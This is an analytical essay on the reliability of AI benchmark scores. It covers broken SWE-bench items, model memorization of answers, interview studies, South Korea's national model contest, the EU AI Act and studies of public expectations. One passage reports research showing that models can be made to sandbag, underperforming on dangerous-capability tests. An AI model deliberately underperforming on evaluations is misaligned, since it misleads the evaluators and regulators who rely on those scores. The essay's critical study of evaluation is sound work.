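Each item in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, is a bug report or change request from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code and has to write a change, and hidden tests then check that the change works and breaks nothing else. OpenAI had experts review 1,699 items from an earlier benchmark and kept 500. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (OpenAI, August 2024) presented this set as a more reliable measure of ability to solve real-world software issues.

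SWE-bench Verified became a standard benchmark in model launches, and OpenAI dropped it eighteen months later. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the items were responsible, the company audited 138 items that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each item.

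Serious faults appeared in 59.4% of the audited items. In 35.5%, the tests required details that were not in the report. One item, for example, was a request for better handling of Python type hints, but its tests failed any solution without a function called `get_annotation`. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. One set of tests covered three bugs, although the model had been told about only one.

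The 59.4% applies only to items that a strong model had trouble with. It amounts to 82 faulty items, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark, and the 362 unaudited items may contain more. If none of the 82 could be solved fairly, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. Progress may have slowed largely because few solvable items were left.

But models had solved some of the unfair items. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added 6.2 percentage points to its score on a 500-item benchmark. For one item, its reasoning included a parameter that the tests required but the report didn't mention, and the software version that had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each item. All three could reproduce parts of some problems or their official fixes.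 Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one item when given only the item's ID.

The score was too low in some places because the tests rejected good work, and too high in others because the models had memorized the answers. These errors don't cancel out, and their net effect will differ from model to model.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and withdrew the recommendation five months later. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public items had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the items are broken; its automated review found 200 and its human reviewers found 249. An independent audit, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, put the share of items that no model could fairly solve at 15–24%.

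At the upper end of that range, the best fair score would be 76%, below what models were already getting. Loose tests may explain part of the excess. For 9.4% of the items, the fault human reviewers chose most often was a test that lets incomplete fixes pass. The automated review put that share at 4.1%. Copying may also explain some of the excess. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models took solutions from the projects' commit histories, the public logs of past changes.

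The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* raises the possibility that OpenAI had a strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can inflate its rivals' scores. That is possible, but OpenAI also published evidence against its own GPT-5.2 and later reversed its advice.

In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) makes the stronger complaint that OpenAI published its findings without saying which items it had judged faulty, so nobody else can recalculate a model's score on the sound ones. Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish an audit trail and a second score for any cleaner part of the benchmark. The second score would use the same split between verified and doubtful items, and reporting it would have taken OpenAI little extra work because it had already labeled the items.

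Developers evidently know about these problems. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it added a note about evidence of memorization to the model's SWE-Bench Pro score, and Anthropic included a similar footnote in its release of Claude Opus 4.7. Both companies still published the scores. OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on an internal coding test, up from 68.5% for its predecessor, but it did not describe the test or give results for other companies' models. Keeping a test private protects it from contamination, but it also prevents readers from checking the score.

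### Low scores stop a model, high scores don't launch it

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people for *More than Marketing?* who had used benchmarks in their work or decided against using them. Eight worked in research, eight in product roles and three in policy. Everyone used benchmarks to compare models, but few treated a score as proof that a model was good enough for a job.

Developers were more likely to stop a model because of a poor score than to release one because of a good score. One research engineer called a very bad result a "hammer blow" that could end a project. A research scientist at a company said that when a score dropped, colleagues would go back and look for a mistake. The same scientist was "very nervous" when people proposed launching something because of a benchmark.

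This practice can make sense for people deciding whether to release a model, even though a low score is generally weaker evidence about ability than a high one. If a new version does worse than the old one on the same test and setup, something has probably gone wrong, whatever the test measures. Rejecting a decent model also does less harm than releasing a bad one, at least when there are others to choose from. It makes less sense to reject an unfamiliar model because of a low score from a setup that didn't suit it.

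Researchers were more willing than product and policy people to accept a higher number as success. One researcher said a paper won't get published unless it beats the benchmark. Product and policy people wanted to know what a model could do in absolute terms, and they found public benchmarks too different from their own uses. One participant, who studied medical models, said scores on multiple-choice questions had not carried over well to clinical settings. An engineer compared a benchmark score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but misleading for comparing two people. Several participants were writing their own benchmarks, while one company's chief technology officer relied on checking outputs by hand.

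The researchers interviewed 19 people in September 2024, all in the United States and 16 of them men. They found participants through professional networks, social media posts and referrals from other participants, which tends to recruit people who already think about evaluation. The accounts also don't fully agree. A software developer said he had never seen anyone decide for or against a launch because of a benchmark, which is hard to reconcile with the "hammer blow" account.

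### Eight researchers who ask their colleagues

Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, interviewed eight computer science researchers about leaderboards, which are public rankings built from benchmark scores or users' votes. The eight were five doctoral students, one master's student and two postdoctoral researchers.

Seven of the eight chose models mainly on the advice of people they knew. One estimated that recommendations accounted for 90% of their usage. They trusted colleagues more than independent testers, and independent testers more than the companies selling the models. Seven also knew that companies could tune a model to a fixed benchmark. Those who consulted rankings used them to narrow the field before trying a few models on their own work.

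Sadeghi and colleagues call this a paradox because the researchers distrusted rankings but used them anyway. It isn't much of a paradox, since a rough guide can be worth consulting when there are dozens of models to choose from. The evidence for it is also weaker than the paper suggests. Sadeghi and colleagues describe all eight researchers as skeptical users, but they coded six as having this attitude and three as using leaderboards as a filter. Five had known little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand, and the interviewer showed everyone a visual guide to the main types, so some of the distrust may have formed during the interviews.

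The scores meant very little to some developers and model users. One researcher didn't understand what it meant for a model to score 68% or 72% on MMLU. This is a different problem from over-reading a score, and more caveats wouldn't fix it.

All eight preferred leaderboards based on people's votes between two models' answers, partly because they found them easier to understand. Five mentioned that people could manipulate the votes. Researchers in other fields felt no pressure to compare their work with the top-ranked models, but those in language processing said that reviewers expected it, so they may have to cite a ranking even if they doubt it.

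Five of the eight wanted scores for separate tasks instead of a single total, and the paper recommends that leaderboards provide them. (Seven wanted prices, the most common request.) A recent result suggests how separate scores would help. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 points to 164 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering alone. At launch, OpenAI had described Astra as state-of-the-art in software engineering. That may be true on the benchmarks OpenAI selected, but a programmer who read only the overall index would have had no reason to question the claim.

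All eight participants came through one university's computer science department or through personal referrals. Some already knew the interviewer, who also coded all the transcripts. The study is a reasonable source of ideas about how researchers choose models, but "seven of eight" is not an estimate of the percentage among researchers in general.

### Whether professionals over-read scores

In the two interview studies, most of the people who worked with models would have tried a model on their own code before acting on its benchmark score. They were much more careful than the reader critics of benchmarks often picture, who sees a number and acts on it. Ganhotra, for example, describes an imaginary engineering director who reads "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganizes a team around the model.

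The interviews are some evidence that professional users discount scores more than critics assume, but a sample of 27 people, mostly researchers and engineers, can't settle the question. They were describing their own habits, and few people tell an interviewer that they picked a model because it topped a chart. We also learn little from the interviews about executives who approve purchases without using the models much themselves.

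Ganhotra cites a survey of 100 chief information officers at large companies, which found that they had come to routinely use outside benchmark scores when choosing models. These officers are closer to the right group of people, but the survey doesn't show that they over-read the scores. An officer who shortlists models by score and then runs a trial would give the same answer as one who buys the top model. Records of what companies tested before they bought, and whether they switched when a ranking changed, would distinguish these two kinds of buyer.

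Careful users may also depend on scores more than they realize. Most participants in the study by Sadeghi et al. followed advice from colleagues, and some waited to try a model until others had adopted it. If the first adopters chose the model from a leaderboard, the ranking influenced everyone who copied them, including researchers who had never looked at a leaderboard.

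## How evaluators and governments use scores in high-stakes decisions

A company that picks the wrong model from a leaderboard can usually switch to another. Some decisions are harder to reverse, or a mistake in them harms people who had no say. A capability claim is high-stakes when it determines whether a developer releases a model, which safeguards the model needs, what the law requires of the developer, or who receives public money.

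### Who pays for a mistake

Evaluators may want to rule an ability in, by showing that a model has it, or rule it out, by showing that it doesn't. A hospital needs to rule in accurate diagnosis before it relies on a model. A developer that wants to release a model without special safeguards needs to rule out serious help with biological weapons. Mistakes in the two directions hurt different people:

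| Claim | Evaluators accept it, but it is false | Evaluators reject it, but it is true |
|---|---|---|
| The model can diagnose patients accurately | Patients get bad advice | Patients and doctors lose a useful tool |
| The model can help someone build a biological weapon | The developer pays for unnecessary safeguards, and biologists can't get answers to harmless questions | The public faces a danger that nobody is guarding against |
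| This team has the country's best model | Taxpayers fund a weaker team | A stronger team loses its funding |

These costs also affect how much evidence is enough. Let $p$ be the probability that a model has a dangerous ability, $C_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of leaving out safeguards that it needed, and $C_{\text{alarm}}$ the cost of adding safeguards that it didn't need. Adding them has the lower expected cost when

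$$p > \frac{C_{\text{alarm}}}{C_{\text{alarm}} + C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should add the safeguards whenever the chance that the model has the ability is above 5%, even if it probably lacks the ability.

One low score seldom brings the probability down that far. Suppose evaluators start at 30%, and their test gives a high score to 80% of models that have the ability and 20% of models that lack it. After a low score, the probability is

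$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.2}{0.3 \times 0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.8} \approx 10\%$$

If a second test of the same quality also gave a low score, the probability that the model has the ability would fall below 3%, but only if the two tests go wrong for unrelated reasons. If both would miss the ability because the token budget was too small, the second test adds almost no evidence.

Evaluators need several kinds of evidence to judge whether a model has a dangerous capability. A knowledge test such as WMDP is weak evidence alone, because its scores largely follow general reasoning ability. Evaluators might combine such a test with a trial in which novices attempt a harmless stand-in task, some with the model's help and some without. Anthropic made such a judgment in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against weapons misuse. The company could no longer clearly rule out that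 the model had crossed its danger threshold, but had not concluded that it did.

Developers usually want high scores, but on a test of dangerous abilities a low score saves them money. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a European Commission Joint Research Centre review by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, cites research showing that people can make a model underperform on a test, which is known as sandbagging. So a low score that a developer reports on a test of dangerous abilities deserves at least as much checking as a high score it advertises.

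### A contest for a national model

In August 2025 South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT launched the Sovereign AI Foundation Model project, a contest between companies to build a national AI model. Son and colleagues built Soohak for this contest. Three of Soohak's organizers work at the National Information Society Agency (NIA), which supplied its own benchmark, including mathematics, to the contest. Soohak may well have been part of that benchmark, but Son and colleagues don't say how much their test counted.

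Five teams competed in the first stage, which ended in January 2026. Benchmarks were worth 40 points, ratings from a panel of ten outside experts were worth 35, and user ratings were worth 25. According to Digital Today, the benchmark points were split into 10 for the NIA's test, 20 for a set of 13 well-known benchmarks, and 10 for five benchmarks comparing each team's model with a leading foreign model. LG AI Research came first with 90.2 points, and the average was 79.7, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026).

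The ministry had planned to eliminate one team but eliminated two, NC AI and Naver Cloud. The Asia Business Daily reports that only NC AI would have been eliminated on scores alone. The contest required each team to train its model from newly initialized weights, and the ministry found that Naver had reused some existing ones, according to Digital Today's *government to add one elite team in homegrown foundation model project*. The expert panel had to read technical reports and training logs because a model with reused weights can score just as well on benchmarks.

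The startup Motif Technologies then joined through an extra selection round. The second stage kept the 40/35/25 division but changed the tests. Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index was now worth 25 of the benchmark points, and the NIA's test was worth 15. The ministry also split the user-rating points between 49 chief executives of AI startups (15 points) and 185 members of the public (10 points).

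Motif's model led the Intelligence Index by ten points, and in August 2026 the ministry eliminated the company. At first it published only summary figures for each part. Motif filed an objection, and Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, reports that the company wanted an explanation rather than a new result. The other teams agreed to disclosure, and the ministry released the full scores the same day. Kim (2026), in *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round*, lists them:

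| Part (maximum points) | SK Telecom | Upstage | LG | Motif | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index (25) | 8.8 | 9.4 | 7.8 | 11.9 | 4.1 |
| NIA benchmark (15) | 13.4 | 13.3 | 12.8 | 12.7 | 0.7 |
| Expert panel (35) | 29.3 | 29.1 | 29.5 | 27.1 | 2.4 |
| Startup executives (15) | 11.6 | 10.8 | 11.3 | 8.4 | 3.2 |
| Public (10) | 7.5 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Total (100) | 70.6 | 69.9 | 69.0 | 65.8 | 4.8 |

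The government will increase the computing power shared by the three remaining teams from 768 to about 1,000 high-end Nvidia processors, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Motif Scores High on AAII Benchmark but Eliminated in Second Evaluation* (2026).

### Why the leader on the index came last

The official weights are a poor guide to which parts of the evaluation mattered. The expert panel could award up to 35 points, but its marks for the four teams differed by at most 2.4 points. The two groups of users could award only 25 points between them, yet they put the teams up to 5.0 points apart.

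Leaving out only the panel's marks, only the executives' or only the public's would still have put Motif last. Leaving out both groups of users, the executives and the public, would have put Motif second, a tenth of a point behind Upstage, and LG would have been eliminated instead.

Motif complained that the scoring formula had shrunk its lead. The ministry took a quarter of each index score, the obvious rule for a 25-point part, so Motif's 47.4 became 11.9 points and LG's 31.0 became 7.8. No team reached 50 on the index, so every team got less than half of the 25 points. If the ministry had given the best team all 25 points and scaled the others in proportion, Motif would have beaten LG by 78.9 to about 77.6, and LG would have been last. Under the original rule, the index would have needed a weight of about 37%, instead of 25%, for Motif to tie with LG.

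Both scaling rules are defensible, but they eliminate different companies. The best argument for letting the result stand is that the ministry agreed on the criteria with the teams and announced them beforehand, and nobody objected at the time.

The NIA marks also seem to depend on weights that readers can't see. Upstage had a higher raw total than SK Telecom, 732.4 to 728.7, but a lower converted mark. Converting both totals at the same rate would have kept Upstage ahead, so the benchmark's eight areas presumably had different weights.

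Motif also asked whether the users knew whose model they were rating. They apparently did, because the existing user ratings disclosed the developer, according to *독파모 3차 평가, 개발사 가리는 '블라인드' 검토* (김, 2026), a Korean news report from November. By then, the ministry and the teams were discussing whether to hide company and model names in the third stage.

On a five-point scale, the executives gave LG an average of 3.8 and Motif 2.8. With 49 raters, a gap that large is very unlikely to be luck, since the margin of error on the difference is roughly 0.4 if individual ratings have a standard deviation of about one point. But that margin doesn't account for a shared preference for famous companies, which would affect every rater in the same direction. Motif lost 4.8 points to LG across both groups of users and needed 3.2 of them to catch up, so brand recognition would have had to account for two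 thirds of the gap. That seems like a lot, but only a blind test could show how much brand recognition affected the ratings.

The executives were also rating websites that the teams had built around their models, so a clumsy interface could have lowered Motif's score. An industry executive quoted in 서 (2026), *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*, makes this point about user ratings and wants evaluators to record exactly which model version and system people tried.

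### Whether Motif trained for the index

Some people in the industry suspected that Motif's index score was too high to begin with. AfterQuery, an American company that finds models' weak areas on benchmarks and sells training data to improve them, described itself as the "sole data partner" for Motif's model, according to *'독파모 탈락' 모티프 대표 '벤치맥싱 아니다' 항변…"에이전트 성능 위한 협업* (서, 2026). It also advertised the model's results on several benchmarks, including τ³-Banking and Terminal-Bench 2.1, both part of the index. Motif's chief executive replied that Motif had bought data on many kinds of agent tasks to make the model more useful, and that the score rose because the model got better at them.

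The ministry said that Artificial Analysis had found no sign of systematic memorization or overfitting. Critics quoted in *과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토…"벤치마크 비중 낮춰야"* (서, 2026) answered that the firm sees only a model's outputs, not its training data.

The two sides may agree on the facts. A model trained on banking tasks can be good at them without having memorized any test. Its index score would then be accurate for those tasks but a poor guide to its ability at others. Motif's last place on the NIA test is only weak evidence for this explanation, because the four teams' scores were so close and the test covered other things, such as Korean and safety.

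LG's results changed even more. It earned 33.6 of the 40 benchmark points in January, the most of any team, and 20.6 in August, the fewest. The ministry had replaced most of the tests in between, so the drop doesn't by itself show that LG's model got worse.

### Soohak's warning and the ministry's total

Son and colleagues warn against using a single benchmark score in a high-stakes decision. The contest partly followed this advice, since no one test decided who stayed. In the second stage, a benchmark covering eight areas, including mathematics, was worth 15 points out of 100. If the areas had counted about equally, mathematics would have been worth less than two points.

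But the ministry had to eliminate a competitor, so it added everything into one total, which is just as easy to over-read. The expert panel judged documents and interviews, and 15 of its 35 points were for expected impact and contribution. Motif's last place in that total does not show that it had the weakest model, and its first place on the index does not show that it had the most useful one. Publishing all the parts at the start would have let readers see this without anyone having to object, much as Soohak's separate split scores do.

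The ministry rejected Motif's objection in September. According to 김 (2026), *모티프 독파모 이의제기 기각…정부, 구체적 사유는 추후 설명*, the notice gave no specific reasons, but the ministry promised a separate explanation. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, had already questioned whether an evaluation system designed a year and a half earlier was still valid. A third stage, due between the end of 2026 and early 2027, will reduce the three teams to two.

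Companies still in the contest said that benchmarks should count for less. They had all scored below Motif on the index, so they stood to benefit, but one made the fair point that even a fairly small model can raise its score by concentrating on particular tests. Lee Seung-hyun, who teaches at Gachon University, proposed using an outside index only as a pass mark or giving it 20–30% of the total. Lee argued that a higher weight would optimize the national budget for a foreign leaderboard. The second stage gave the index 25%, so this proposal might change very little. Lee's other suggestion, to measure usability with reproducible figures such as response time and running cost, would change more.

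### Benchmarks in the EU AI Act

Korea used a benchmark to help decide who got computing power, and the European Union can use benchmark results to help decide which legal duties a developer has. The EU AI Act gives benchmarks two main roles. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to be appropriately accurate, and requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks for measuring accuracy. Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model as having "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", which evaluators are to assess with suitable technical methods, including benchmarks.

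The Commission can also put a model in this category itself. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including benchmark results and the model's size, training data and number of users. Developers of models in this category must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Eriksson and colleagues also identify a role for benchmarks in the Act's regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out systems under supervision.

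None of these provisions names a benchmark or sets a passing score. The clearest trigger in Article 51 is the amount of computation used in training. The law presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations has high-impact capabilities, but the developer can argue that its model is an exception. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Act lets the Commission fine their developers from August 2026.

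*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford guide for policymakers, states that Article 51 of the EU AI Act already uses benchmark performance to classify risk. The article allows this, but a regulator can classify a large model by its training computation alone. Benchmarks matter more in disputed cases, such as a smaller model that may be dangerous or a large one whose developer says it is harmless.

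Eriksson and colleagues think policymakers should be cautious about relying on benchmarks for high-stakes decisions. They reviewed about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 and grouped the problems they found into nine categories, including poor documentation, gaming and weak construct validity. Some of the research they cite finds that scores on safety benchmarks rise with general capability, so a developer could present gains in capability as progress on safety. They want benchmarks to meet the same demands for transparency and fairness as the models they test.

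The review by Eriksson and colleagues is better evidence of what can go wrong with benchmarks than of how often it does. They searched for publications mainly about the shortcomings of benchmarks, starting from the paper by Raji and colleagues about the "everything" benchmark and following citations in both directions. This search would miss a benchmark that worked well and attracted no criticism.

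### What the Stanford guide asks of a claim

The guide by Salaudeen and colleagues turns their longer paper on validity into three steps. A policymaker first identifies what the claim is about, and in particular whether anyone can measure it directly. The second step is to write the claim out. The third is to ask whether the evidence supports it, using five questions:

- Does the test cover all the relevant cases?
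- Do its results agree with a standard that people already trust?
- Does it measure the ability in the claim, or something else, such as test-taking skill?
- Do the results carry over to other settings?
- What happens to people when someone acts on the results?

The claim that Motif has South Korea's best model has to be judged for a particular purpose, such as writing code or serving Korean businesses, because nobody can measure "best" directly. For coding, the index supports the claim fairly well, since Motif scored 74.9 on Terminal-Bench, far ahead of the other three. For Korean businesses, the support is weaker, because Motif came last on the NIA's test, which was the one that covered Korean. The executives' low ratings also count against the claim, although Motif could reply that ratings with visible company names put startups at a disadvantage.

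The guide recommends requiring developers in critical areas such as healthcare to state, before deployment, which capability claims their evaluations are meant to support and why the evaluations are valid evidence for those claims. Regulators would then have specific claims and reasoning to check.

The guide suggests that benchmark designers should tell readers how to interpret a score, but it doesn't call for margins of error, a minimum number of items, or separate scores by split or subfield. Its question about coverage, however, would be hard to answer without some breakdown. A policymaker could follow all three of the guide's steps and still treat the 0.7-point spread on the NIA benchmark as a real difference between the teams.

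### The case for a single threshold

All of this takes time and judgment, and a company with a lot of money at stake can dispute a judgment. A single threshold is clear, an outsider can check it, and it is hard to dispute afterward. If a rule requires extra safeguards for any model scoring above 50% on some test, a developer under pressure to release can't decide that other evidence outweighs its model's 51%. The more results a judgment combines, the easier it is to find a weighting that gives the convenient answer, as the Korean totals show.

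The Korean contest also required entrants to train their models from new weights, regardless of their total score. Naver had enough points to stay but was eliminated for failing this requirement. The rule suited the contest's purpose because it directly tested for what the government wanted, a model that the country could develop without depending on anyone else's.

A benchmark score is only a proxy for the ability that regulators care about, and it can change with the test setup. Suppose a rule applied to any model that solved 25% of Soohak's Challenge problems in at least one of three attempts. The rule would not cover GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort, where it scored 18.5%, but would cover it at higher effort with a larger token budget, where it scored 29.7%. A developer that wanted to avoid the rule would report the first result. Regulators could specify the setup, but then they would have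 to keep updating it as models and tools changed. A fixed threshold would also give companies a reason to train a model to score just below it, or just above it if the threshold decided who got funding.

A threshold works better as a trigger for investigation than as a final verdict. The EU's computation rule works roughly this way, since a developer whose model crosses the threshold must evaluate it and can contest the classification. For dangerous capabilities, missing a danger can do more harm than an unnecessary investigation, so the threshold should probably be low enough that a single worrying score requires a closer look, even if another score is reassuring.

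## How the public and the press read scores

Someone who passes a hard physics exam can almost certainly add fractions. Employers and universities rely on inferences like this, which mostly work because people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, and people who can do the hard version of a task can nearly always do the easy one. Neither pattern necessarily holds for a language model. How the public reads a score depends on what people expect from a model on other tasks after seeing it succeed or fail at one. Several research groups have measured these expectations.

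### From one answer to another question

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people online how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a given question correctly. The participants then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgments, using questions from 79 tasks in MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of tasks chosen to be difficult for language models.

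For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, participants did not revise their estimate. This counts against the idea that people see one success and expect a model to be good at everything. To find enough pairs that did change people's minds, the researchers trained the small language model BERT to pick likely ones. BERT's predictions suggest that people revise more often after a wrong answer (46% of the time) than after a right one (32%).

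A better model can do worse in practice if people misjudge where it works. In an example from the paper, one model can do only arithmetic, while another can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees the second model's successes might trust it with all three kinds of question. If these are equally common, a third of its answers will be wrong, whereas someone who trusts the first model only with arithmetic gets no wrong answers.

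Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight real models by comparing their answers with BERT's estimates of what people would expect. GPT-4 matched expectations best when a user would accept any answer with a better than even chance of being right. It came last when the user required 99% confidence, but the match scores then ranged only from 0.379 for GPT-4 to 0.392 for Alpaca, a much weaker model. These scores depend almost entirely on the questions a model gets wrong. They imply that people gave GPT-4's wrong answers about a 62% chance of being right, compared with about 61% for Alpaca's. This small difference is weak evidence that stronger models mislead people more, but there is clearer evidence that people were too optimistic about the wrong answers of all eight models.

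### What is hard for people

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people assume that problems hard for humans are also hard for AI. They gave 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test to people and to ChatGPT 3.5. ChatGPT solved 82% of them, and did about equally well on the problems people found easy and those they found hard. The researchers then asked 222 participants to predict how a randomly chosen person had done on particular problems, and 911 others to predict how ChatGPT had done.

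Participants expected ChatGPT to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest. For each 10-point rise in the share of people who got a problem wrong, their predictions fell by about 3 points for ChatGPT and 6 to 7 points for a person. Participants therefore gave human difficulty about half as much weight when predicting ChatGPT's performance as when predicting a person's, although it was almost no use for predicting ChatGPT's results. Their beliefs about other people predicted actual performance much better than their beliefs about ChatGPT did.

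A single example moved expectations in the same way. When participants saw ChatGPT solve a problem that most people get wrong, their confidence that it would solve another hard problem rose by about 13 points more than when they saw it solve an easy one. Failure on an easy problem hurt its reputation by about 5 points more than failure on a hard one. If published scores have the same effect, results on olympiad or research problems will raise public expectations the most, including for abilities that those problems do not test.

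Judging AI by human difficulty sometimes gives the right answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, did much worse on the hard half of OlymMATH than on the easy half. Dreyfuss and Raux say that their ChatGPT results are not a general claim about AI.

Practice only partly corrected this error. In another experiment, 117 participants made 60 choices between giving a problem to a person and giving it to an AI, and learned each time whether their choice had succeeded. People solved 78% of one set of problems and 23% of the other, while the AI solved 66% of both. The best policy was to use people for the first set and the AI for the second, which would solve 72% overall, while using the AI throughout would solve 66%. By the end, 34% of participants chose the AI for both sets when it had a name and appeared to type its answers, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a black box.

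The same habit can make people give up on a useful system. Users of Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions on a parenting website, rate most of its answers as highly useful. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expectant parents some of its failures. One group saw mistakes that a person might make, such as explaining where to install a car seat when asked which brand to buy. The other saw stranger mistakes, such as answering the same question with advice on baby food. Other parents had rated the two kinds of answer as equally useless.

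The strange mistakes reduced trust by 75% more than the ordinary ones. Afterward, 39% of the parents who had seen strange mistakes chose a link to the chatbot, Dewey, over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who had seen ordinary ones. Only 1.3% and 3.3%, respectively, went on to use Dewey. Those percentages represent about 6 and 15 people, so the difference in use is less reliable than the difference in link choices and could easily change if the study were repeated.

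### One ability or several

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people think of an AI as having one general ability. The researchers gave 203 people 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or an AI. The researchers chose AI models that were about as accurate as the human partners on each topic, so differences between the estimates for AI and human partners mostly reflected beliefs about AI.

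The third of participants who received no feedback expected an AI partner to beat them by 3.0 questions out of 12 and a human partner by 0.8. The rest saw the real scores after every set. After 16 sets, those with a high-scoring partner still rated an AI partner about 0.6 of a question above an equally good human partner.

Participants also expected an AI's scores on the four topics to rise and fall together much more than a person's, although the actual patterns for AIs and people were nearly identical. After a first round with a weak AI partner, they lowered their estimates for all four topics, including the two where they had guessed too low. They still saw some differences between topics, because a statistical model with a separate ability for each topic fitted their estimates better than a model with a single ability.

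The expectation was wrong in this experiment, in which participants were judging one AI and needed to notice where its performance was uneven. It is more reasonable as a general belief about AI, since Ho and colleagues found that a single capability number explains most of the variation in benchmark scores.

Expectations also carry over from one kind of work to another. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people use a simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. If someone's estimate of its accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their starting estimate for the next was 3 to 4 points higher. Some carryover seems reasonable, since a system that is good at one task is somewhat more likely to be good at another, though the researchers think a rational user would start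 afresh each time. It is more worrying that people revised their estimates only about half as much as the evidence justified, because a mistaken first impression could last.

Most of the models in these experiments are long out of date, and Biswas and colleagues used scripted answers instead of a model. The findings are about how people draw inferences, so better models do not invalidate them. However, high expectations do less harm when a model usually meets them. People have also used chatbots for several more years since the earlier experiments, and their expectations may have changed.

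### The missing experiment

The main gap in these studies is that participants saw single answers or results on short quizzes, not published benchmark scores. A benchmark score of 87% summarizes many more answers, but readers usually haven't seen any of the questions and have to guess from the benchmark's name what they test. No study seems to have directly compared readers of a headline score with readers of a breakdown.

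The study closest to this topic is *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023). In it, 225 participants each labeled 30 items in one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images or identifying birds. Some worked alone, some had help from an AI they were told was 90% accurate, and some were also told when an item belonged to a category the AI did badly on. The AI was right on 95% of ordinary items, 40% of one weak category and 20% of another.

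On the review and bird tasks, participants who saw the breakdown did significantly better than those who worked alone, while those who saw only the headline figure did not. But the difference between these two groups was not significant overall on any task. The breakdown helped most clearly with two similar woodpecker species, where people who had been warned stopped following the AI's mistakes. The warnings didn't help with the categories of fake reviews where the AI was weak, probably because participants couldn't identify the fakes themselves. Both groups trusted the AI about equally.

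With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. It also gave people the breakdown when they needed it, one item at a time, while someone choosing a model from a benchmark table has to remember or look up the relevant row. The experiment therefore offers modest support for publishing breakdowns, mainly for readers who can use them.

A published score may also persuade people less than seeing the system get things right. *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* (2022) cites earlier work showing that people rely on a system more when told it is accurate, but that seeing it make correct recommendations has a stronger effect. But *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026) reports that city staff in Amsterdam said raw scores would incline them simply to pick the top model.

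In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed ten experienced practitioners a topic breakdown of LMArena, a public ranking based on visitors' votes between two models' answers, and let them reweight the topics. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the breakdown led to better judgments. Reweighting the topics could change the order, since one model, minimax-m1, was 19th overall and first in mathematics.

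LMArena's scores also depend on how well the public judges individual answers. Jung and colleagues found that, on mathematical questions with a definite answer, voters chose the right response over a wrong one only 74% of the time. When both responses were right, voters still picked a winner in 56% of cases, apparently influenced by the style of the explanation. Readers who take a high mathematics rank on such a site to mean that a model's mathematics is correct are therefore reading too much into it.

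### Claims without a number

Many people never see a score, only a sentence such as "AI solves olympiad problems". Linguists call this a generic, a general statement with no "some" or "most" to limit it. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, tested how 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees read such statements. Each participant rated 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine on five-point scales. Different participants saw the same conclusion as a generic ("statins reduce…"), in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "might".

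Participants thought the generics applied to more people than the past-tense versions (by 0.36 points) or the hedged versions (by 0.30) did. They found the hedged versions less credible than the generics, by 0.14 points, but the past-tense versions very slightly more credible, by 0.05. A writer therefore loses little by reporting what happened in a study instead of stating a general truth.

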